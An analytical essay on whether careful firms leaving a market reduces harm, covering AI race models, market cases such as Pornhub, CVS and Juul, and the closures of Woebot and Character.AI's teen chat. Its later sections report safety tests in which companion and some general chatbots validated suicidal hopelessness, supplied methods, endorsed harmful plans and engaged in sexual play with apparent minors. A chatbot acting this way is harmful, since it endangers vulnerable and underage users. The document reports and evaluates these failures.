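All the teams in the model choose the same level of safety, but we can use its rules to work out what would happen to a team that chose full safety while its rivals kept to their usual level. If μ and e are both 1, that team would win one race in eight against a single rival, instead of one in two. Against four rivals, it would win about one race in 15,600. Few investors would back it, so it would probably have to leave or become less careful.

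More competitors can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be strong enough to compete with full safety precautions. For example, when μ is 4 and e is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. In that case, a withdrawal could slightly raise the risk.

It is also unclear whether a developer that keeps an AI system to itself should tell its rivals what the system can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race was safest when nobody knew anyone's ability. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back.

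Fernández Domingos and Han ran a race experiment that put real people in a similar position. They recruited 338 participants online, 44% of them South African, and analyzed 2,888 choices between Safe and Unsafe development. Each race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the prize if they were level.

Players also earned points in every round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But a setback wiped out a player's whole score. A player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group.

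Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 points from a race of average length. If one always chose Unsafe instead, the Safe player's expected score dropped to about 5. The Unsafe player could expect about 109 points when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 12 when it was 90%. A careful player therefore did very badly against a careless one at every level of risk, even when the careless player would have scored more by choosing Safe.

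People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. But among players who were tied with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. After a round in which both chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices.

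Winners also tended to have chosen Unsafe more often than losers, as expected, since an Unsafe move covered more ground. The experiment left out some real-world pressures. Players risked only their own points, which may have made them more careful than a company whose product endangers strangers, but they also had no customers to lose or regulator to fear, which may have made them less careful.

### What keeps careful firms in the market

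Experts disagree about which pressures are stronger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one expert predicts that market forces will lead firms to release models they know will probably do great harm. Another expects developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash it would cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result.

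A good reputation lets a careful firm charge more. Akerlof noted that disappointed customers can retaliate against a brand by no longer buying anything that carries its name. Suppose a firm's reputation earns it an extra $5 a year from each user, which is worth $50 today at an interest rate of 10%. If cutting back on care would save $20 per user before anyone noticed, the firm does better by staying careful. But if there is only a one-in-three chance that users ever find out, the expected loss is about $17, and cutting back is more profitable. Reputation therefore protects users least when harm is hard to detect. It also takes time to build, and Yara ran out of money within about a year.

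Business customers can test products and negotiate contracts more easily than most individuals can. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model to several firms that sell competing products based on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The company that provides the model may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Demand for reliability could therefore keep careful app makers in business while doing less for the developers of the underlying models. Even firms that invest more than would maximize the industry's profits may still not invest enough to protect the public.

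A firm can also offer a guarantee that a careless rival would lose money by copying. In the table of five chatbots, informed users would pay $80 more for the safest than for the most dangerous. If the safest firm promised $20,000 for each harm, it would expect to pay out $4 per user. The most dangerous firm would expect to pay out $20 per user on the same promise, but copying it would still be worthwhile because the firm could pass as safe and charge $80 more. Assuming that users value the promise at the amount they expect to receive, the payment would have to exceed $100,000 per harm to make copying unprofitable. Somebody would also have to establish which harms the chatbot had caused, and the firm would need enough money to pay. Yara had less than $1 million, so it could not have covered ten claims of that size.

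If firms could prove their harm rates cheaply, the downward spiral could reverse. The safest firm would publish its rate and charge $125. Users would then think worse of the firms that stayed silent, so the next safest would publish too, and so on until only the most dangerous had nothing to gain by publishing. In practice, as Erlei and colleagues point out, sellers choose what to disclose, and AI developers can publish only their favorable test results. Certificates could provide better proof, but they may also attract firms with something to hide.

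### Evidence from the AI industry

There is little direct evidence on how these pressures balance out. Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first. For example, a developer that delays a model for more testing could lose customers to a less cautious rival. They give no figures for how many customers careful firms lose this way.

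There is little evidence on how much safety measures reduce risk, or how consistently companies follow them, because companies and governments do too little monitoring and incident reporting. Even so, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, when most such measures were voluntary. This is weak evidence that companies can be careful and still compete, because publishing a plan costs much less than delaying a product.

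## What happened when careful suppliers left other markets?

Researchers have tracked where customers went after several suppliers withdrew from other markets. The best measurements are for websites that blocked visitors from whole US states.

### Adult websites

Twenty-five states have passed laws since 2023 requiring pornography websites to check that visitors are at least 18, for example by asking for government ID. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, including adults. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, suggest that Pornhub was too well known to risk ignoring them too, after a 2020 scandal over child abuse videos. The other two relied on state laws being hard to enforce against foreign companies.

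Brown and colleagues used browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones, collected from 2022 to 2024 by the market research company Comscore. Pornhub left different states at different times, so they could compare the change in time people spent on adult sites after it left a state with the change over the same weeks in states where it was still available. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that use would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups. The trends were similar before the blocks.

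Comscore knows where its panelists live, so it can also detect when they get around a block. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites, about 50 were already on sites that never complied. Another 30 stayed on the compliant sites, mostly through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make users appear to be somewhere else. Another 10 moved to non-compliant sites, and people stopped spending the last 10 on these sites.

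| | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that ignored the laws | 50 | 60 |
| Sites that complied | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

We can calculate from these figures that the non-compliant sites' share of viewing rose from 50% to 67%, while total viewing fell by 10%. The compliant sites lost only 20 of their 50 hours, and half of those went to non-compliant sites. By the harm condition, total harm would rise only if an hour on a non-compliant site did more than twice as much harm as an hour on a compliant one. This assumes that the people who stopped watching came to no harm and that watching through a VPN is no more harmful than watching without one.

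Users could not have reached Pornhub by VPN if it had closed everywhere, as Yara did. The diversion rate would then have been 20% if all 30 of the VPN hours had ended, and 80% if they had all moved to other sites. The rate would probably have been in the upper part of that range, since people who bother to use a VPN are presumably keener than those who give up.

The users who moved spent almost all of their diverted time on XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues tracked more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no meaningful shift toward them.

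### Why searches exaggerate the shift

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg et al., 2026) studied the same laws using Google searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for a major non-compliant site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. These changes in search volume do not show that nearly everyone who left the first site moved to the second.

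But Pornhub started out larger. Comscore's panelists had spent about 45% more time there than on XVideos, so a 48% rise at the smaller site would not make up for a 51% fall at the larger one. The time they spent on XVideos also rose by only about 33%, and on XNXX by about 20%. New visitors probably search for a site's name more often than regular visitors do, which would make searches rise faster than use.

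Google also works out a searcher's state from their internet address, so someone who uses a VPN to keep visiting Pornhub can look like someone who has stopped. But Lang and colleagues found that searches for these sites generally track visits to them, so searches are a reasonable guide to the direction of the change but a poor guide to how many people moved.

### What the website study leaves open

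The laws were meant to protect children, but Comscore's panel contains only adults. The indirect evidence on teenagers is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without.

The panel also misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktops, whereas Pornhub reports that about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. The researchers followed each state for only about two months after the block, though the effects were stable during that time.

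Pornhub left because of a law, so its exit differs from that of a founder who closes a product out of conscience. Complying with an age-check law also doesn't make a site safer for the adults who use it. Brown and colleagues make no claim about whether anyone was better or worse off. Pornhub's earlier decision to remove every video from unverified uploaders is a closer parallel to a careful withdrawal. Brown and colleagues cite work by Madio and others, who found that this removal also sent users to competing sites.

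### Polluting plants

When a company sells a factory, the buyer can keep running it as before. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that US firms under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to firms under less pressure, and that pollution did not fall.

In a 2022 draft, Duchin and colleagues studied 888 deals between 2000 and 2020, involving 1,105 plants. For each toxic chemical, they compared releases from sold plants with those from plants that kept the same owner. They found no difference in how releases changed, either in total or relative to production. The buyers and sellers did not clean up their other plants either.

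The buyers were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be privately owned and 5.1 points less likely to have an environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating, which many investors use to judge a company's conduct. On average, though, the buyers were less likely to default than the sellers, so they were not firms on the verge of bankruptcy with little to lose from a lawsuit.

In this case the diversion rate was effectively 100%, but the new owners polluted about as much as the old ones, so total harm stayed roughly the same. This is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that production becomes more harmful when it moves to less scrutinized firms. But it isn't conclusive, because the plants report their own pollution and an owner under less scrutiny might report less carefully. The draft also leaves out sales involving private equity and other financial firms.

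The sellers hardly fit the definition of careful suppliers. They tended to sell their dirtiest plants, often after bad publicity about the environment. After the sales, their ESG ratings rose and their regulatory enforcement costs fell by more than 70%. Their share prices also rose when they announced the deals. Many of the buyers were existing business partners. In *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), Xu says a seller can arrange to keep buying what the plant produces. An AI developer could similarly close its own companion app but keep selling the underlying model to other companion apps.

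Something similar has happened with greenhouse gases. Berg, Ma and Streitz (2024), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, estimate that companies' sales of polluting assets after the 2015 Paris climate agreement moved 369 million metric tons of emissions to new owners, largely from Europe to the rest of the world. In a 2023 version, they found that large emitters had cut their emissions by 11–15% relative to less prominent public companies, mainly by selling facilities; closures did not contribute. The 369 million tons are existing emissions that changed hands, so they are not evidence that the new owners pollute more. But a company can report lower emissions after such a sale without having reduced anyone's exposure to climate change.

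### CVS and cigarettes

On September 3, 2014, the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 stores and began a campaign to encourage smokers to quit. Its customers could buy the same cigarettes elsewhere, so the withdrawal could not send them to a worse product, but it might have had no effect.

Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy’s Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, followed 8,952 households that recorded their shopping. Among the 185 that had bought cigarettes only at CVS, 31% stopped buying them for at least six months, compared with 19% of households that had bought only from other stores. After adjustment for differences between the groups, including how much they had been buying, the CVS-only households were 38% more likely to stop.

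Some of those households would have stopped anyway. In a separate comparison, Polinski and colleagues found that 17% of CVS-only households had stopped over a similar period a year earlier, against 27% after the withdrawal. The rate for everyone else was 12% both times. If the extra 10 points were due to CVS, then about 12% of the households that would otherwise have continued gave up, which implies a diversion rate of about 88%. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 100 CVS-only households in each year.

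The same researchers also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the market with three states where it had no stores. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, or about five packs each, and put this at 1% of sales. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because if 95 million packs were 1% of sales, the average smoker would have been buying more than two packs a day.

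The estimate also looks too large to be the result of one chain's exit. Pharmacies of all kinds sold only about 4.5% of US cigarettes in 2009, according to *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy policy* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022). Even if CVS had made every one of those sales and 12% of them had disappeared, the total would have fallen by only about half a percent. CVS's advertising may have persuaded some people who shopped elsewhere to buy fewer cigarettes, or the states may have differed in other ways. CVS funded the study that produced the estimate, and all its authors worked for CVS at the time.

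Phillips and colleagues had no such ties. They used a national survey of 13,814 smokers in metropolitan areas, conducted before and after the withdrawal. Daily smokers, who averaged 14 cigarettes a day, did not cut down measurably more in places with many CVS stores. But in the areas where CVS had the largest share of pharmacies, people who smoked only on some days smoked about 29% fewer cigarettes on those days, relative to the trend in areas with no CVS.

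Occasional smokers buy on impulse more often than daily smokers, so removing cigarettes from behind a checkout counter probably affects them more. Daily smokers will go to another store. The heaviest smokers were therefore probably the most likely to switch stores, and the people who depend most on a chatbot may likewise be the most likely to switch to another one.

### Juul's flavors

By the end of 2018, Juul accounted for about three-quarters of US e-cigarette sales, and teenage vaping had risen along with its sales. Juul was not an obviously careful company, and it started withdrawing flavors under pressure from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But it did withdraw them, and its rivals did not have to do the same.

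In November 2018 Juul took its mango, fruit, creme and cucumber flavors out of stores but kept selling them on its website. Its sales recovered within weeks and eventually passed their earlier level, according to *ACS study*, a Cancer Letter report on American Cancer Society research. Many customers seem to have switched to Juul's mint flavor, which stayed in stores, while others went elsewhere. Sales of fruit flavors grew at a competitor, NJOY, after Juul pulled mango. In an American Cancer Society statement, the researchers concluded that when rules have exceptions, "the market will fill the void."

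Morean, Bold and colleagues (2020), in *High school students' use of JUUL pod flavors*, surveyed students at four Connecticut high schools before and after this first withdrawal. The share who had used Juul in the past month fell from 30.2% to 25.6%. Among those who still used it, mango became much less popular and mint somewhat more so. Use of any vaping device also fell, from 34.0% to 29.7%, so other brands did not make up the difference in these schools. But nationally, vaping among high school students rose from 20.8% in 2018 to 27.5% in 2019. Neither result shows whether the withdrawal worked, because four schools are too few and national vaping might have grown even faster without it.

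Juul stopped selling the sweeter flavors online in October 2019 and dropped mint entirely in November. In early 2020 the FDA began enforcing a ban on cartridges in any flavor except tobacco and menthol, whoever made them. The ban did not cover disposable e-cigarettes.

*E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type* (Ali, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) tracked store sales. Between August 2019 and May 2020, mint fell from 47.6% of cartridge sales to 0.3%, while menthol rose from 10.7% to 61.8%. Disposables rose from 10.3% of all e-cigarette sales to 19.8%. Adult Juul users in *Response to Flavored Cartridge/Pod-Based Product Ban among Adult JUUL Users* often found it easy to switch from mint to menthol because both flavors contained nicotine.

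That near-doubling came as total sales fell from 22.0 million units in a four-week period to 17.1 million. By these figures, cartridge sales fell by about 6 million units and disposable sales rose by about 1.1 million, so disposables replaced only about a fifth of the lost cartridge sales. The true share may be higher, because the data exclude online sales and specialist vape shops, which together made up about half the market. An outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries in 2019 probably also discouraged people from vaping.

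Student surveys show a similar pattern. Wang, Neff and colleagues reported in *E-cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students* (2020) that the share of high school vapers who mainly used disposables rose from 2.4% to 26.5% in a year. Over the same year, the share of high school students who vaped at all fell from 27.5% to 19.6%. These figures imply that the share of all high school students who mainly used disposables rose by about 4.5 percentage points, while the share who vaped in other ways fell by about 12 points. The rise in disposable use therefore offset a little over a third of the decline in other vaping.

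Disposables came to dominate the market. *Health Risks Associated with Adopting New-Generation Disposable Products Among Young Adults* attributes their growth to falling prices, more liquid per device, and higher nicotine concentrations. In July 2020, the FDA told the maker of Puff Bar, a popular brand, to remove its flavored products. Puff Bar soon returned with synthetic nicotine to avoid the agency's rules, according to *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration enforcement policy on flavored e-cigarettes*.

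Even so, *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Park-Lee, Jamal and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7.8% of high school students were vaping in 2024. About 690,000 of them mainly used disposables, compared with 790,000 in 2020. Disposables had become the main type of e-cigarette among a much smaller group of young users. Total e-cigarette sales still rose by 47.0% between 2019 and 2023, according to Truth Initiative (2025), an anti-tobacco organization.

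The typical e-cigarette used by teenagers probably became more addictive, but far fewer teenagers used one. Juul's withdrawal can explain only part of these changes, since the FDA's ban and the lung injuries came at almost the same time.

### Drugs for executions

Some drug makers have refused a customer, as Google did with Project Maven. In 2011 Hospira, the only US maker of the anesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it. The Italian authorities oversaw the factory where Hospira planned to make the drug, and Hospira could not guarantee to them that prisons would not use it in executions. The same year, the Danish company Lundbeck restricted sales of another drug, pentobarbital.

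Several states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order under lighter federal oversight, or to the sedative midazolam. Oklahoma used midazolam in 2014 to execute Clayton Lockett, who took 43 minutes to die, though the state's investigation mainly blamed a badly placed intravenous line. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024.

Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016 and have since risen. Drug shortages delayed some executions, but courts were also imposing fewer death sentences. The suppliers' refusals may have reduced executions for a time while making some of those that went ahead more painful, but nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

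### What makes replacement likely

| Who left | What replaced them | Diversion | Effect on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub and other compliant sites, in some states | The same sites through VPNs, and XVideos and XNXX | About 20% of viewing time moved, 20% ended and 60% stayed | Unknown |
| Firms selling polluting plants | New owners under less scrutiny | About 100% | No measurable change in pollution |
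| CVS (tobacco) | Other stores selling the same cigarettes | Very roughly 88% of the CVS-only households that would otherwise have kept buying | Probably a small fall |
| Juul (sweet flavors, 2018) | Juul's mint and rivals' fruit flavors | High, since Juul's own sales soon recovered | Unclear |
| Juul (mint, 2019) | Menthol and disposables | Disposables replaced about a fifth of lost cartridge sales in stores | Fewer teenage users, for several reasons |
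| Makers of execution drugs | Other drugs, compounding pharmacies and nitrogen | Not measured | Unclear |

Easy switching makes replacement more likely but does not guarantee it. XVideos was free and easy to reach, but half of the time users stopped spending on the compliant sites did not go to any other adult site. Of the CVS-only households that would otherwise have kept buying cigarettes, very roughly nine in ten still bought them, even though they had to go to a different store. Addiction probably explains much of the difference. Chatbots are as easy to switch as websites, so how much of a closed chatbot's use moves to others may depend mostly on how attached its users are.

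Other suppliers can also only replace the one that left if they have the capacity to serve its customers. XVideos could handle more visitors at little cost, and other stores already stocked cigarettes. States that wanted sodium thiopental had no other US manufacturer to buy from, so they had to change their methods. Chatbot companies are usually closer to XVideos, except when the withdrawn product is a leading model that no other company can yet match.

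Weak enforcement lets suppliers sell what a more cautious firm has stopped selling. XVideos and XNXX kept operating because states found it hard to pursue them, and Puff Bar got around the FDA's rules. The FDA's ban worked on the products it covered. By May 2020, flavors other than mint, menthol and tobacco made up less than 1% of cartridge sales in stores. Sales grew in disposables, which the ban had exempted.

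Other firms replace a departing supplier most completely when it hands over what it used to make its product. The buyer of a chemical plant gets the equipment and often the customers. An AI developer gives the next supplier a similar head start if it sells its app and user accounts or publishes the model behind them. Yara closed its app and released only its safety tools, so a rival would have had to attract Yara's users itself.

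## What happened after therapy and companion chatbots withdrew?

Woebot closed its app to everyone in June 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s chat freely with its characters. Both had far more users than Yara. No one seems to have tracked either group of users as closely as Brown and colleagues tracked visitors to adult websites. The best evidence comes from small developers who recruited some of these users and from safety tests of the products the users could have moved to.

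### Woebot's closure

Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, launched Woebot in 2017 as a chatbot that taught cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and question distorted thoughts. The conversation followed a decision tree. Users picked a suggested reply or typed their own, and at certain points the software analyzed their text to choose the next branch. Woebot told new users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person, and not to use it as a replacement for therapy.

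A scripted chatbot can misunderstand people, but it only gives prewritten replies, so it is much less likely to start agreeing with a user's delusions over a long conversation.

Woebot was also one of the few such apps with trial evidence. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks of Woebot or to an ebook about depression. The Woebot group then averaged 11.1 on a 27-point depression scale and the ebook group 13.7, a moderate difference, but the groups did not differ in anxiety. The participants knew which treatment they had, and 31% of the ebook group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. A review, *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, describes another trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression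 about as well as a CBT group led by a clinician. Neither trial provides much evidence about people in crisis or about longer use.

Woebot Health had raised $123 million, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*. In 2021 the FDA gave its postpartum depression program a Breakthrough Device designation, which is meant to speed up review of promising devices. But in April 2025 the company emailed users that its app would close on June 30. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that users could download their conversations until then.

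Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for selling the product as a treatment. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), she said this was already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. Generative AI made it worse, because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on language models. In her view, AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it. She kept a team of nine to work on something new that would not need the FDA's approval.

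Woebot had already built a generative version. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the scripted version in a two-week trial of 160 adults. The researchers all worked at Woebot Health. Users were similarly satisfied with both versions, but they confirmed that the generative one had understood their problem 98% of the time, against 69% for the scripted one. The team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke its rules against giving medical advice, making diagnoses or using offensive language. The worst lapse was a cheerful remark about "creating memories" to a user with a hangover.

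The trial took place in October 2023 and excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or who planned or intended to. It therefore shows that a cautious company could control a language model in short exercises with lower-risk users. The company never put this version on general sale.

The FDA's advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression in November 2025, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). The next month, the FDA cleared an app that its maker calls the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to a language model. The law firm Steptoe describes it as a diabetes app that helps patients adjust their insulin.

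Woebot fits the definition of a careful developer better than most, since it paid for trials and sought FDA approval. But it withdrew mainly because that route cost too much. Makers of general-purpose chatbots didn't have this cost because they don't sell them as treatments. This resembles the cost pressure in the lemons model, except that a regulator added to the cost.

It is unclear how many people lost a chatbot they still used. *Woebot*, from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, cites 1.5 million downloads of the Woebot app by September 2023, but many of the people who downloaded it had presumably stopped using it. Remaining users could turn to other mental health apps such as Wysa, Youper and Earkick, to companion apps, or to ChatGPT and its rivals. Woebot was free and available at any hour, so a waiting list for a human therapist was a poor substitute.

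### Character.AI's ban on minors

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with its characters, and the company promised a new system for checking ages.

Character.AI was under heavy pressure when it banned teens from talking to its chatbots. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, describes several lawsuits. One was over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself minutes after talking to one of the company's characters. Another alleged that a chatbot had told a young user that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Character.AI and six other companies.

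The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told the BBC that it had been "aggressive" about safety, but campaigners disagreed. In the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, the online safety group Internet Matters said the protections should have been there from the start. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, said it had taken sustained pressure from the media and politicians to make the company act. The ban is therefore a test of what happens when a supplier withdraws, but it provides little evidence about suppliers who leave out of conscience. The ban did not save the company, which was bankrupt within a year, Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*.

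Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, welcomed the ban but said the company had not dealt with the effect of suddenly cutting off children who had become emotionally dependent. Matt Navarra, a social media consultant, told the BBC that Character.AI would have to keep teenagers interested or they would move to less safe alternatives.

### The developers who wanted those users

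Some users did move to other chatbots. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found Reddit threads where many teenagers were asking for alternatives, and interviewed four developers who had built such alternatives.

Dennis Colley launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026 and said its core users were roughly 16 to 25. "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," he said. In Paris, Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and promoted it through a list of more than 40 Reddit pages. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. If a user went quiet for several days, an automated system emailed them a message such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

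Minh Luong's OpenCharacter was much larger, with 100,000 users by his count. He got the first 10,000 by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and said people came from Character.AI communities almost immediately. Users could connect their own AI models, including some that had their safety guardrails removed and would "pretty much say anything". Most chats were romantic or sexual role-play, and the users seemed young, but he collected no data on their ages. He has since sold the platform.

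Campo and Luong could both read their users' conversations, but Seewa AI told users that what they said stayed between them and their companion. The fourth developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, runs a role-play app called AICHIKI from Romania, where he and his wife review flagged chats themselves. He had raised the minimum age from 13 to 16 but thought stronger age checks would only drive users away.

The Bureau's reporters reviewed dozens of platforms and found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". This is good evidence that worse products exist and that their developers went after Character.AI's users. But we can't work out the diversion rate from it, because the reporters chose examples, the user counts came from the developers, and nobody knows how many of those users were under 18 or had left because of the ban.

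### How many users moved

These apps are small compared with Character.AI, the platform the teenagers left. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users in 2024. If only one in 20 was under 18, the ban affected a million people. OpenCharacter could have taken at most a tenth of them, and Seewa AI at most 0.04%, even if all their users were teenagers Character.AI had excluded. Small apps could account for most of the excluded users only if there were very many of them or one was very popular.

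Larger competitors had more capacity. Similarweb (2025), which estimates web traffic, ranked the companion site PolyBuzz as Character.AI's closest competitor in November 2025, followed by OpenAI's website. Similarweb (2026) gave the same order for January, after the ban. These rankings don't measure how many people moved between sites, and under-18s could have moved in large numbers without changing them.

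Other teenagers may never have left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use it, describes the platform's age limits as weakly enforced and easy to evade by signing up with a false age, though its evidence that minors still get in is anecdotal. These teenagers resemble the people who kept visiting Pornhub through a VPN, except that by posing as adults they also lose any protections the platform reserves for teenagers.

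Brown and colleagues' comparison of states would be hard to repeat for Character.AI, because it seems to have excluded minors everywhere on the same date. A researcher could instead compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the ban, using browsing records or surveys that include minors. The difference would show how much time the younger group moved to other chatbots and how much less time they spent on chatbots overall.

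Researchers could also measure diversion in China. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to remove their AI companion apps in July 2026. Because these companies withdrew together, their users had fewer large suppliers to turn to than Character.AI's did. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, but such stories don't show how many users suffered or for how long.

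### Companion chatbots compared with general-purpose ones

Tests of the products themselves give clearer evidence. Companion chatbots have done worse than general-purpose ones in every comparison so far, with the exception of one general-purpose model.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) held 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, posing as teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, had a drug problem or had been sexually assaulted. Two pediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 83% of the general-purpose assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companion chatbots'. The assistants referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, and the companion chatbots did so in 11%.

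Liao and colleagues tested the public versions of these products in longer conversations. A language model played six characters, including a teenage girl and an elderly person, who were either thinking about suicide or actively planning it. The model held 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and a second model counted harmful behaviors, such as validating hopelessness or discouraging contact with other people. Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, averaged 15.1 of these behaviors per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots.

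The general-purpose chatbots behind that average varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5 had 1.4 and GPT-5.5 had 2.1, but xAI's Grok 4.3 had 12.0, about as many as the better companions. Without Grok, the general-purpose average would be about 2.7. A teenager who moved from Character.AI to Claude or ChatGPT would probably be better off, but one who moved to Grok might not be. The companion apps also gave more dangerous responses as the user's situation became more dangerous. They were much more likely to glorify suicide, encourage the next step or supply methods when the user was planning it.

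OpenAI's GPT-5.4 counted the harmful behaviors and might have favored OpenAI's own chatbot, but this is unlikely to explain the ranking because it gave Claude an even better score. A more serious weakness is that six experts approved the definitions of harmful behavior but did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them. The characters were also modeled on people in Singapore, some of whom wrote in Singlish, which may have confused some chatbots more than others.

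### Are therapy chatbots safer?

Whether Woebot's users moved to something worse depends on a different comparison, between therapy apps and general-purpose chatbots. Here the results conflict.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025), a psychiatrist posed as three troubled teenagers and asked 10 chatbots to endorse six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating a 24-year-old teacher. The chatbots endorsed about a third of the proposals. Nine of the 10 supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month, and none supported trying cocaine. ChatGPT, Gemini and three of the four chatbots sold as therapeutic support endorsed one idea each, while the fourth, Earkick, endorsed three. One therapist character on Character.AI endorsed one idea and another endorsed three. The companions Replika and Nomi endorsed the most on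 average. The same psychiatrist chose the chatbots and scored the answers, so small differences mean little, but the test gives no evidence that chatbots sold as therapy were safer.

*AI Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for children, was harsher. Working with psychiatrists at Stanford, its researchers exchanged over 3,100 messages with five apps while posing as users aged 8 to 15. They rated Wysa's consumer app "Unacceptable". It had played sexual games with researchers posing as 13-year-olds, celebrated purging, and let teenagers leave its suicide crisis pathway after they denied once that they were at risk. Wysa has more than six million users and was one of the two AI products Yara recommended when it closed. Common Sense Media had already given the same rating to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental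 health support for teenagers, so a teenager who switched from Wysa to any of them would still be using a product rated "Unacceptable".

Two apps did much better, with Alongside rated "Low" risk and Sonar "Minimal". Sonar uses AI only to assist human coaches, who send every message, and Alongside alerts school staff when a conversation seems risky. When the researchers simulated a crisis, a person phoned the supposed child's guardian within 15 minutes. But Alongside labeled one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". Young people get both apps through schools, so someone who had lost Woebot could not simply download either one.

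Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores while Common Sense Media was testing them. Youper, which had over three million users, disappeared shortly after the researchers sent preliminary findings to the companies. Neither company explained its exit publicly or referred its users elsewhere, whereas Woebot had given two months' notice. These exits also complicate the idea that careful suppliers leave first, because Earkick had done worse than ChatGPT in Clark's test. Some of its users may therefore have ended up with a safer product.

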